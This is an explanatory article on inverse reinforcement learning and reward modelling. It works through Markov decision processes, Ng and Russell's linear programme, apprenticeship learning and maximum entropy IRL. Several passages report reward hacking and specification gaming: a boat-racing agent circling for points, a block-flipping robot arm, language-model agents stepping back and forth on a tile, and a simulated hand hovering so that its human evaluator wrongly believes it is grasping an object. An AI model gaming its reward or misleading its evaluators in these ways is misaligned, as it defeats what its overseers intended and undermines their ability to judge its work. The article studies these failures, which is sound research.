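# Inverse reinforcement learning and recursive reward modelling as ways to teach AI systems human values

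## The problem of telling a machine what people want

Value learning is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to have machines infer what people want from evidence, so that no designer has to write the goal down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses people's behaviour as the evidence. For example, a program might observe which routes a driver chooses and infer what the driver cares about. Reward modelling uses people's judgements of how good a system's actions were, and recursive reward modelling adds AI assistants to help people judge work they could not assess alone. The first algorithms, from 1998 to 2004, learned from behaviour and assumed that the person being observed acted optimally. Between 2016 and 2018, much of the research turned to asking people for their judgements instead.

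These methods mostly try to learn what one user intends on one task, which is narrower than the term "human values" suggests. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly set aside the questions of whose preferences a system should follow and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

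All of this work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error rather than by showing it the right actions. The agent tries an action, receives a number, and over time shifts towards actions that have led to high numbers.

In a simple example, an agent moves between two rooms, A and B, each with a red button and a green button. The red button keeps the agent where it is, and the green button moves it to the other room. The agent receives a reward of 0 for each step it spends in A and 1 for each step it spends in B.

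The agent's current room is the *state*, and pressing a button is an *action*. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next that follows an action. Here the transitions are certain, but in general they have probabilities; for example, a robot that reaches for a cup sometimes knocks it over. The number the agent receives at each step is the *reward*, and the rule that assigns those numbers is the *reward function*. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

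The last ingredient is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 a step from now and 0.81 a step after that. Writing γ for the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards in order, the agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite even when the task never ends. States, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

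The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards an agent can expect when it starts there. An agent that starts in B and presses red forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that starts in A earns nothing on its first step, but pressing green moves it to B, so its total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

No other choice does better. Pressing green in B would yield 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10. Pressing red in A would yield 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 9. The best policy is therefore green in A and red in B, with values 9 and 10. Since each room offers two buttons, there are only four fixed policies to compare:

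| Button in A | Button in B | Value of starting in A | Value of starting in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | red | 9 | 10 |
| red | red | 0 | 10 |
| green | green | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| red | green | 0 | 1 |

The check in the last paragraph is a small case of Bellman's equation, which holds in any MDP with finitely many states and actions:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

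Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. A state's value is the highest total of immediate reward and discounted future value that any action in that state offers. Economists use the same equation to estimate people's preferences from their choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their work alongside inverse reinforcement learning.

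### Why a hand-written reward fails

So far, we have assumed that the reward function is given. That is reasonable for chess, where a win can be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is much less clear what numbers would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg.

The standard example of what can go wrong is an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The point of the game, as most people understand it, is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and the researchers assumed that points would be a good enough stand-in for racing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared.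 The agent caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly here. A reward of 1 that repeats at every step is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, as in room B, while a boat that drives the course once passes a limited number of targets. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the failure to a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, as happened in the boat race. They use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose.

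A better reward would probably fix the boat race, but the list of conditions a reward must include tends to grow. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the blue block, and a designer who forgets either condition leaves a loophole. A stronger learning algorithm is more likely to find the loophole, so a mistake that is harmless with a weak agent can ruin the results of a stronger one.

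*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) writes a reward function as a short program, an agent trains on it, and the language model revises the program based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform hand-written ones, but they still do not reliably produce the behaviour the designer had in mind. Among 67 policies that learned to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In another task, a simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch earned a good score even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with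 more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. There were only two raters, both authors of the study, but the force measurement does not depend on their judgement. The study's explanation, that a task description usually states what to achieve but leaves out most of how to do it, seems right.

Even a language model that has read about thousands of races can collect points instead of racing. The boat agent of 2016 had no idea what a race was. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on a text version of the boat race on a small grid, where the agent earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction and a hidden score tracks real progress round the circuit. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini ended up repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and back off it, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps. Neither model was given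 the goal, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence comes from smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that Çağatan and Zhao trained by reinforcement learning on the visible points. All of them settled into the same back-and-forth. The two largest ended with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near 0, compared with a hidden score of 48 for the model that drove laps.

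Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, saying that the models immediately find a habit that earns points and never try a lap. Their figures suggest that the reward is also at fault. The model that drove laps collected only about 24 visible points, hardly more than the 22 for shuffling on the spot, so the points give an agent almost no reason to race.

### Copying, inferring and asking

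Value learning starts from the observation that people have the information the machine lacks. Leike and colleagues write that on most real tasks the objective is "only indirectly available through the intentions of the human user". The proposal is to learn the reward function from evidence of those intentions instead of specifying it in advance.

The most direct way to use that evidence is *imitation learning*, which skips the reward. It takes a record of the states a person encountered and the actions they chose, and trains a policy to act the same way. It does not need to assume that the person acted well. OpenAI listed it as one possible remedy for the boat's behaviour, because nearly all human players try to complete the course, and a policy that copied them would too.

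Copying what someone does does not teach an agent why they do it. Suppose an agent has copied someone who presses green in A and red in B, and an electrician then swaps the wiring, so that green keeps you in place and red moves you. If the agent starts in A, it keeps pressing green and stays there for ever, for a total of 0. If it starts in B, it presses red, moves to A and gets stuck there, for a total of 1. Another limit, which Leike and colleagues point out, is that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source.

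Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first such methods in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior". From presses of green in A and red in B, the method infers that B gives more reward than A. An agent with that reward can plan again after the rewiring, pressing red in A and green in B to get 9 and 10 as before. Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust note that Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past sales alone cannot show what a lower tax would do. An estimate of what car buyers want can be used to predict its effect.

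The inference needs an assumption about how what people want relates to what they do, which researchers call a *behavioural model*. Ng and Russell assume that the *demonstrator*, the person whose behaviour the system observes, acts optimally. Showing a machine what you want can also be laborious. Leike and colleagues note that telling it you would like coffee at eight every morning is much easier than making yourself coffee at eight for several days while it watches.

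In reward modelling, people judge outcomes instead. For example, someone watches recordings of ten steps in room A and ten steps in room B, and says the second is better. Many such judgements go into training a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would judge an outcome. Its predictions then serve as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The judge doesn't need to know which button does what. Krakovna and colleagues argue that it is often easier to tell whether an outcome has been achieved than to specify it.

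Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as learning the "What?" separately from the "How?". This applies equally to IRL, which they class as a form of reward modelling that uses behaviour as the feedback. In practice, learning from demonstrations requires people who can do the task at least tolerably well, while learning from judgements only requires people who can recognise a good result.

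### How much the evidence determines, and how good it is

Two difficulties follow the subject through its whole history, and the two rooms are enough to show both.

The first problem is that the same evidence can fit many reward functions. Someone who presses green in A and red in B may get a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The same presses would be best if the reward in B were 100, or if the rewards were −5 in A and −4 in B. They even fit a reward of 0 everywhere, because then every policy is equally good. Watching for longer does not help, since the person will keep pressing the same buttons. Researchers call this the problem of *identifiability*, which is whether even unlimited evidence would single out one reward function.

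The ambiguity is harmless while all the remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour, but it can matter when circumstances change. Suppose that moving from A to B now carries a one-off penalty of 20. The old button presses are consistent with B's reward being either 1 or 100. If it is 1, the move is worth 9 − 20 = −11 and the agent should stay put. If it is 100, the move is worth 900 − 20 = 880 and the agent should go.

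The second difficulty is that people make mistakes, both in what they do and in what they say about outcomes. Imagine a person who prefers B but has the buttons the wrong way round. In A they press red, hoping to leave, and stay, while in B they press green, hoping to stay, and leave. An observer who assumes that the person understands the buttons will wrongly conclude that they prefer A, because they act exactly as someone who preferred A would. More data of the same kind would only make the observer more certain. This mismatch between the assumed model of behaviour and how people actually behave is called *misspecification*. People may also learn what the buttons do as they go along. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods that allow for human error still assume that the person's policy never changes.

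Human judges also make mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues report a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. Judges can also be wrong when no agent deceives them, because some things do not show on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the raters' verdicts on whether a task was complete correlated closely with the benchmark scores on simple table-top jobs (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). On the care-robot tasks, where success can depend on how hard the robot presses, the correlation was 0.36. The raters also agreed with each other far more about whether a robot had done the task (0.83) than about whether it had done it in the way they expected (0.54), which is the kind of judgement needed to catch the backwards hopping.

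## 1998 to 2004: inferring a reward from optimal behaviour

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*). He offered no algorithm. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard for a scientist to write down. The other motive was teaching machines by demonstration. Russell argued that a reward carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does.

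Economists had been asking a similar question since 1938, when Paul Samuelson began the theory of revealed preference, which infers what consumers prefer from what they buy. Control engineers had their own version. Adams and colleagues trace it to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964 and now consider it almost indistinguishable from IRL.

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell (2000) start with an easier problem than Russell's earlier one. They assume that there are finitely many states and that we know the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's whole policy π, and they ask which reward functions make π optimal.

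Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state. Let P_π be a table with a row for each state, giving the probabilities of the next state when the demonstrator acts as usual. P_a is the same table for some other action a. The values V of following π then satisfy

V = R + γP_πV, so V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Its entries count the discounted number of visits to each state from each starting point.

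For π to be optimal, no switch to another action may lead to a better next state on average. The immediate reward drops out of this comparison, because it depends only on the current state. So P_πV must be at least P_aV in every row, and putting in the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Bellman's equation guarantees that checking single switches is enough.

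In the two rooms, the observed policy is green in A and red in B. Both presses end in B, so both rows of P_π are (0, 1). Pressing the other button always ends in A, so both rows of P_a are (1, 0). With a discount factor of 0.9, the rows of the inverse are (1, 9) and (0, 10): someone who starts in A spends one step there and the equivalent of nine in B. The values are therefore V_A = R_A + 9R_B and V_B = 10R_B. In both rooms the condition comes down to V_B − V_A ≥ 0, which is

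R_B ≥ R_A

Under these assumptions, we can infer nothing more from the button presses. Rewards of 0 and 1 satisfy the condition, but so do rewards of 0 and 0. The zero reward satisfies it for any demonstrator in any environment, because the left side is then always 0. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this solution degenerate because it makes every policy optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that the same is true of any reward that is equal in all states.

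An obvious fix is to replace "at least" with "greater than". *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this strict condition holds if and only if π is the only optimal policy. The change would rule out rewards of 0 and 0, but it assumes that the demonstrator never faced a tie for the best action. It would still allow rewards of 0 and 0.001 as well as 0 and 1,000.

It isn't clear who noticed the ambiguity first. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell, while Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 paper.

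### Choosing one reward from many

Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose, among all the rewards that pass, the one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by most. In each state they take the gap between the observed action and the next best one, and add up the gaps. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps, so they also cap the size of each reward at some number R_max. Finally, they subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently:

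maximise Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state s.

For the two rooms, the quantity to maximise is 2(R_B − R_A) − λ(|R_A| + |R_B|). With R_max set to 1, any λ below 2 gives rewards of −1 in A and 1 in B. Any λ above 2 gives 0 and 0 again, because the penalty outweighs the gap between the rewards. No value of λ gives 0 and 1, the rewards we started from, as the only answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a cut-off always exists, and suggest setting λ just below it to get the simplest reward that is not zero.

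Rewards of −1 and 1 lead to the same button presses as 0 and 1, but the error can matter once another penalty is added. Suppose again that moving from A to B carries a one-off penalty of 20. With R_max at 1, staying in A for ever is worth −10 and moving is worth −1 + 9 − 20 = −12, so the agent stays. With R_max at 2, staying is worth −20 and moving is worth −2 + 18 − 20 = −4, so it goes. The person's behaviour is identical in the two cases. The agent's decision changed because of the cap, for which Zhu and colleagues write that users can pick "their favorite positive number". As they say, the cap does not affect which states get a reward, but it does affect how much a reward is worth relative to anything else.

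The remedy is therefore a heuristic and not evidence, as Ng and Russell acknowledged by calling their criteria "natural heuristics". Behaviour does provide evidence against the zero reward, since if all buttons were equally good, it would be a coincidence for someone to press the same ones every time. But it can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 100, because a person with a mild preference for B presses the same buttons as a person desperate to be there. Choosing the widest gap assumes that preferences are as strong as the cap allows, and the penalty assumes that people care about few things. Later methods have needed something similar. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024), for example, picks the reward under which the expert most outperforms a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random.

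The heuristics can still work well. Zhu and colleagues ran the linear programme on a 16-by-16 grid, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put and 10 percent of moves were random. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 means the same pattern, and a random guess would score about 0). The best policy under the recovered reward matched the true one in 94 percent of the squares. In the other 6 percent, the two policies' actions are presumably equally good under the recovered reward, because the programme accepts only rewards that make the observed policy optimal. This is a single map, though, and the method was given the complete optimal policy.

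### Large state spaces and recorded behaviour

A table of rewards is no use for a car, whose position and speed can take infinitely many values. For such cases Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are fixed numerical descriptions of a state:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

The designer chooses the features φ, and the algorithm finds only the weights α. A policy's value is then a sum, with the same weights, of the values it would have if each feature alone were the reward, so the problem stays linear. There are now infinitely many optimality conditions, one or more for each state, so Ng and Russell check only a sample of states. There may also be no choice of weights that makes the observed policy optimal. They therefore allow violations but count them double, so a positive gap of size x adds x to the score and a negative gap of size x subtracts 2x.

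More realistically still, we may have only recordings of what the demonstrator did. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes Ng and Russell's procedure for this case. It starts with a randomly generated policy and uses many trial runs to estimate how much of each feature that policy and the demonstrator collect. A linear programme then finds the feature weights that give the demonstrator the largest lead over that policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, the procedure adds it to the list of policies to compare with the demonstrator, and the cycle repeats. The procedure needs a simulator to test these policies.

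Ng and Russell's test problems were small. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a replication published on GitHub by Shaz-5, describes two of them. In one, an agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid from the bottom left corner to the top right, with a 30 percent chance that each move goes in a random direction. The other is the "mountain car", a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. On the grid, the replication recovered a reward close to the true one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call the original algorithm for learning from recorded behaviour "not very practical/efficient but still important first step", which seems fair.

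Real recordings may also not fit the assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. Someone who likes a change of scene might press green in both rooms, walking back and forth. Green is best in A only if B is at least as valuable as A, and best in B only if A is at least as valuable as B. Only equal rewards meet both conditions, and with any penalty the linear programme returns 0 for both rooms. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is the likely result whenever an expert pursues a series of conflicting subgoals. In their example, the game of snake, the food reappears somewhere else each time the snake eats it. Their solution is to cut the recording into stretches and infer a separate reward for each. Methods that allow the demonstrator to make random mistakes began to appear in 2007.

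### Matching the expert without finding the reward

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel, then at Stanford, and Ng changed the goal to building a program that would perform as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, whatever those were. Their first example is driving. A driver weighs many aims against each other, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, maintaining speed, staying off the kerb and not changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could write down the right weights.

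They too assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, w*·φ(s), where w* is the unknown list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. To keep the scale fixed, the absolute weights in w* may add up to at most 1. The central idea is the *feature expectations* of a policy, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

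The value of the policy is then w*·μ(π). In the two-room example, the features are "is in A" and "is in B". Someone who starts in A and follows the best policy has feature expectations of (1, 9), the same visit counts as before. Someone who never leaves A has (10, 0).

It follows that two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible set of weights. If a learned policy π̃ comes within a distance ε of the expert's feature expectations μ_E, then

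|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the fact that the length of w* is at most 1. The learner only needs to match μ_E, which it can estimate without w* by averaging over recordings of the expert.

Abbeel and Ng find a match with the following loop:

1. Take any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
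3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for w, work out its feature expectations, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 estimates the expert's reward much as Ng and Russell did. It uses the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting data into two classes, uses to find the boundary between them.

Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (1, 9) and the loop starts with the policy that never leaves A, with expectations of (10, 0). The difference is (−9, 9), so weights of about −0.71 for A and 0.71 for B give the widest margin. The best policy for those weights is green in A and red in B. Its feature expectations match the expert's, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. The behaviour is exactly right, although the person's real rewards were 0 for A and 1 for B.

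The loop generally ends with a collection of policies. Whatever the true weights are, at least one of these policies performs at most ε worse than the expert, but nobody knows which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a person examine them and choose one. Alternatively, the program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the expert's.

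An agent can match the expert on average without behaving like the expert. The person who walks to and fro between the rooms has feature expectations from A of about (5.26, 4.74). The loop matches these with a lottery: on 47 percent of runs the agent never leaves A, and on the rest it moves to B and stays there. The lottery is just as good for someone who cares only about time spent in each room, but it is useless for someone who enjoys the walk, because no feature records walking. The guarantee therefore depends on the list of features. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features miss part of the true reward, the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in any state, but this bound is little help if the missing part is what mattered.

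The guarantee holds even if the expert isn't optimal, but it ensures only that the learner does about as well as the expert. Adams and colleagues cite Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's objection that a poor expert therefore produces a poor learner. Syed and Schapire's 2008 method can do better than the expert by using prior knowledge of how the features matter.

### The grid and the motorway

Abbeel and Ng first tested the loop on grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had a 10 percent chance of carrying a reward, and 30 percent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The features recorded which region the agent was in. They compared the loop with three forms of imitation. The first copied the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied one rule throughout each region.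 One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random with the same frequencies as the expert.

The loop came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copier needed. The region-by-region imitators never came close, because a single rule for each region of 256 squares is too crude. The guarantee in Abbeel and Ng's theorem requires far more demonstrations than the loop needed in this experiment. With 64 features and their discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 100,000 to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a score that differs from the expert's by at most a tenth of the maximum score. The method's main attraction is that this number depends on the number of features, not the number of squares.

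The loop had two advantages over the copier in this comparison. Its features could represent the true reward exactly, and it could compute the best policy for any weights because it had a model of how moves worked on the grid. So the experiment is better evidence for the value of describing the reward correctly than for the claim that inferring rewards beats imitation in general.

The driving test used a simulated motorway where the learner's car was always faster than the traffic. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. Of the 15 features, five gave the car's position across the road (three lanes and the verge on either side) and ten gave the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers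 chose a policy by looking at the results.

The learned drivers resembled their teachers in all five styles. The nice demonstrator and its imitator both spent 60 percent of the time in the right lane, and the demonstrator never crashed while the imitator almost never did. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7 percent of the time and its imitator 13.3 percent. Some figures matched less closely. The nasty demonstrator spent 47 percent of the time in the middle lane, and its imitator 32 percent. Since nobody had written down a true reward to score the policies against, the results could be judged only by these figures and by how the driving looked to the method's designers. Arora and Doshi say IRL gained wide attention through a later application, in which a remote-controlled helicopter learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot.

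### Performing like the expert and knowing what the expert wants

Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward. Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. Arora and Doshi recommend judging an inferred reward by how much value the resulting policy loses under the true reward. By that standard, the algorithm does very well as long as the learner stays in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

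Russell argued for learning rewards on the grounds that they survive a change of environment, and there is some evidence that they do. Adams and colleagues describe a 2013 comparison by Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin, in which inferred rewards clearly beat direct imitation once the researchers altered the environment's dynamics. When the dynamics stayed fixed and the reward was complicated, estimating the reward only added error. Kareem Amin, Jiang and Singh later studied a version of the problem in which an agent works for a person on one task after another, gets a new demonstration whenever its choices surprise the person, and tries to keep the number of surprises low.

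Abbeel and Ng's figures show how such a surprise could arise. In one of the five driving styles, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane for the full two minutes and ignored all other cars. The learned policy did the same. The reward weights behind it were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane, −0.51 for the right lane, −0.01 for the left verge and −0.02 for the right verge. This reward works well on the simulated motorway. But if roadworks closed the middle lane, driving on the verge would score higher than using either open lane, and the two minutes of driving contain no evidence of whether the demonstrator would agree.

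## 2006 to 2026: allowing for random error, from taxi routes to Google Maps

Suppose a driver regularly travels between the same two places. One road takes 10 minutes and the other 12, and the driver takes the faster one on 73 percent of trips. If the reward depends only on time and every choice is optimal, both roads can be the best choice only if time has a weight of zero. The person who walked back and forth between the two rooms also forced the reward to zero, and almost any recording of real behaviour will do the same, because people miss turnings, GPS receivers misplace cars, and no list of features covers everything a driver cares about.

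Ng and Russell had already let their method violate some of its conditions in return for a penalty. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, developed the idea for outdoor robots that plan their own routes. Their method searches for reward weights that make each demonstrated path score higher than every alternative by a margin, which grows the more the alternative differs from the demonstration. "Slack" variables let a path fall short of its margin, but add a penalty when it does. In one test, training on a path that kept to the road produced routes that kept to the road in another part of the map, and training on a stealthier path produced stealthy routes there.

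Slack lets the method tolerate slow trips, but the method can then ignore how often they happen. If the penalty is proportional to the slack, and large weights are penalized only lightly, the method increases the weight on travel time only until the fast road beats the slow one by the required margin. It reaches the same weight whether a driver takes the fast road 60 percent or 99 percent of the time.

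### Errors that depend on the stakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each action as evidence from a demonstrator who tries to choose well and sometimes fails. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. They assume that

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a))

where α expresses how much confidence we have in the demonstrator. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as α grows the behaviour approaches perfection. This behavioural model is known as *Boltzmann rationality*, because the formula has the form that physicists use for the probability of a system's energy states.

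In the two rooms, with rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B, pressing green in A is worth 9 and pressing red is worth 8.1. With α = 1, the person presses green with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), or 71 percent. If the reward in B were 5, the gap would be 4.5 and the person would press green 99 percent of the time. The frequency of mistakes therefore shows how strongly someone prefers B, which perfect behaviour would not reveal. But α and the reward appear only as a product. A careless person with a strong preference (α = 0.2, reward 5) also presses green 71 percent of the time, so the observer has to assume one value to learn the other.

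The observer then applies Bayes' theorem. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, and ends with a new distribution over rewards. A program that has to act on this distribution can plan for the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this is the best choice because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. They also show that, when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards acts as a prior that favours values near zero, and their linear programme returns the most probable reward under that prior.

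Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two flawed demonstrators. One was a reinforcement learner stopped before it finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. The comparison was not demanding, since the older algorithm assumes flawless demonstrators. But neither demonstrator's errors exactly followed the formula the Bayesian method assumes, so the formula can help without being exactly right.

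### From matching features to the exponential formula

Abbeel and Ng's learner matched the expert's feature expectations, but often needed a random mixture of policies to do it. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different mixtures give the same match and that the method has no rule for choosing one. Of the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature expectations, they choose the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had argued for this principle in 1957 as a way to fit the data while assuming as little else as possible.

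Write ζ for a path, f_ζ for its feature counts (miles of motorway, say, or the number of left turns) and f̃ for the average counts in the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ_ζ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ for the feature counts and η for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

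−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + η = 0

and so

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ·f_ζ).

The multipliers θ are reward weights, and θ·f_ζ is the total reward of the path, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. Ramachandran and Amir assumed this exponential form, whereas here it follows from matching the counts and maximising the entropy.

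It remains to find θ. The average log-probability of the demonstrated paths is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

and the derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of f_ζ under the model. Hence

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ | θ) f_ζ

which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. If drivers use more motorway than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. When actions have certain outcomes, L has no false peaks, so repeated small steps in the direction of the gradient find the best weights. There the two sets of counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

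For the driver with two roads, the only feature is minutes. The observed average is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 12 = 10.54. With a starting weight of 0, both roads are equally likely and the expected average is 11 minutes, so the gradient is −0.46. Adding that to the weight gives −0.46, at which the model puts 72 percent of trips on the fast road and the expected average falls to 10.57 minutes. The gradient is now −0.03, and the weight settles just short of −0.5 after a few more steps. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the ratio 0.73/0.27 is 2.7, which equals e^(2c) when the penalty c for each minute is about 0.5. This estimate can be used to make predictions, unlike the penalty of zero that came from assuming perfect optimality. If the 10-minute road closed and a 15-minute one opened, the model would predict that 18 percent of trips would use the new road, since e^−1.5/(1 + e^−1.5)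 = 0.18.

A city has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the destination. At each junction, they add up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip. The ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. A second pass works forwards from the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate the expected traffic on each road, which is enough to compute the gradient.

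They argue that scoring whole paths is better than scoring single turns, as Ramachandran and Amir's model does. If a driver has three equally good routes and two of them share their first turn, the turn-by-turn model gives a 50 percent probability to the third route and 25 percent to each of the other two. The path model gives each route a third, which seems right if all three are different. But if the two that share a turn differ only in which side of a car park they pass, the driver is really choosing between two routes, and the turn-by-turn model's split is more accurate.

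The 2008 paper's method has a clearer fault when actions have uncertain outcomes. In that case it uses an approximation that multiplies each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of its chance events. For example, a person might choose between a certain reward of 3 and a gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability. The gamble is worth only 2 on average, but its paths add up to 0.5e⁰ + 0.5e⁴ ≈ 27.8, compared with e³ ≈ 20.1 for the safe option, so the model predicts that people will gamble 58 percent of the time. Rawat and Rust call this a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart and colleagues removed it in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices and lowers the figure to 27 percent. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022), this was by then the most popular formulation of inverse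 reinforcement learning.

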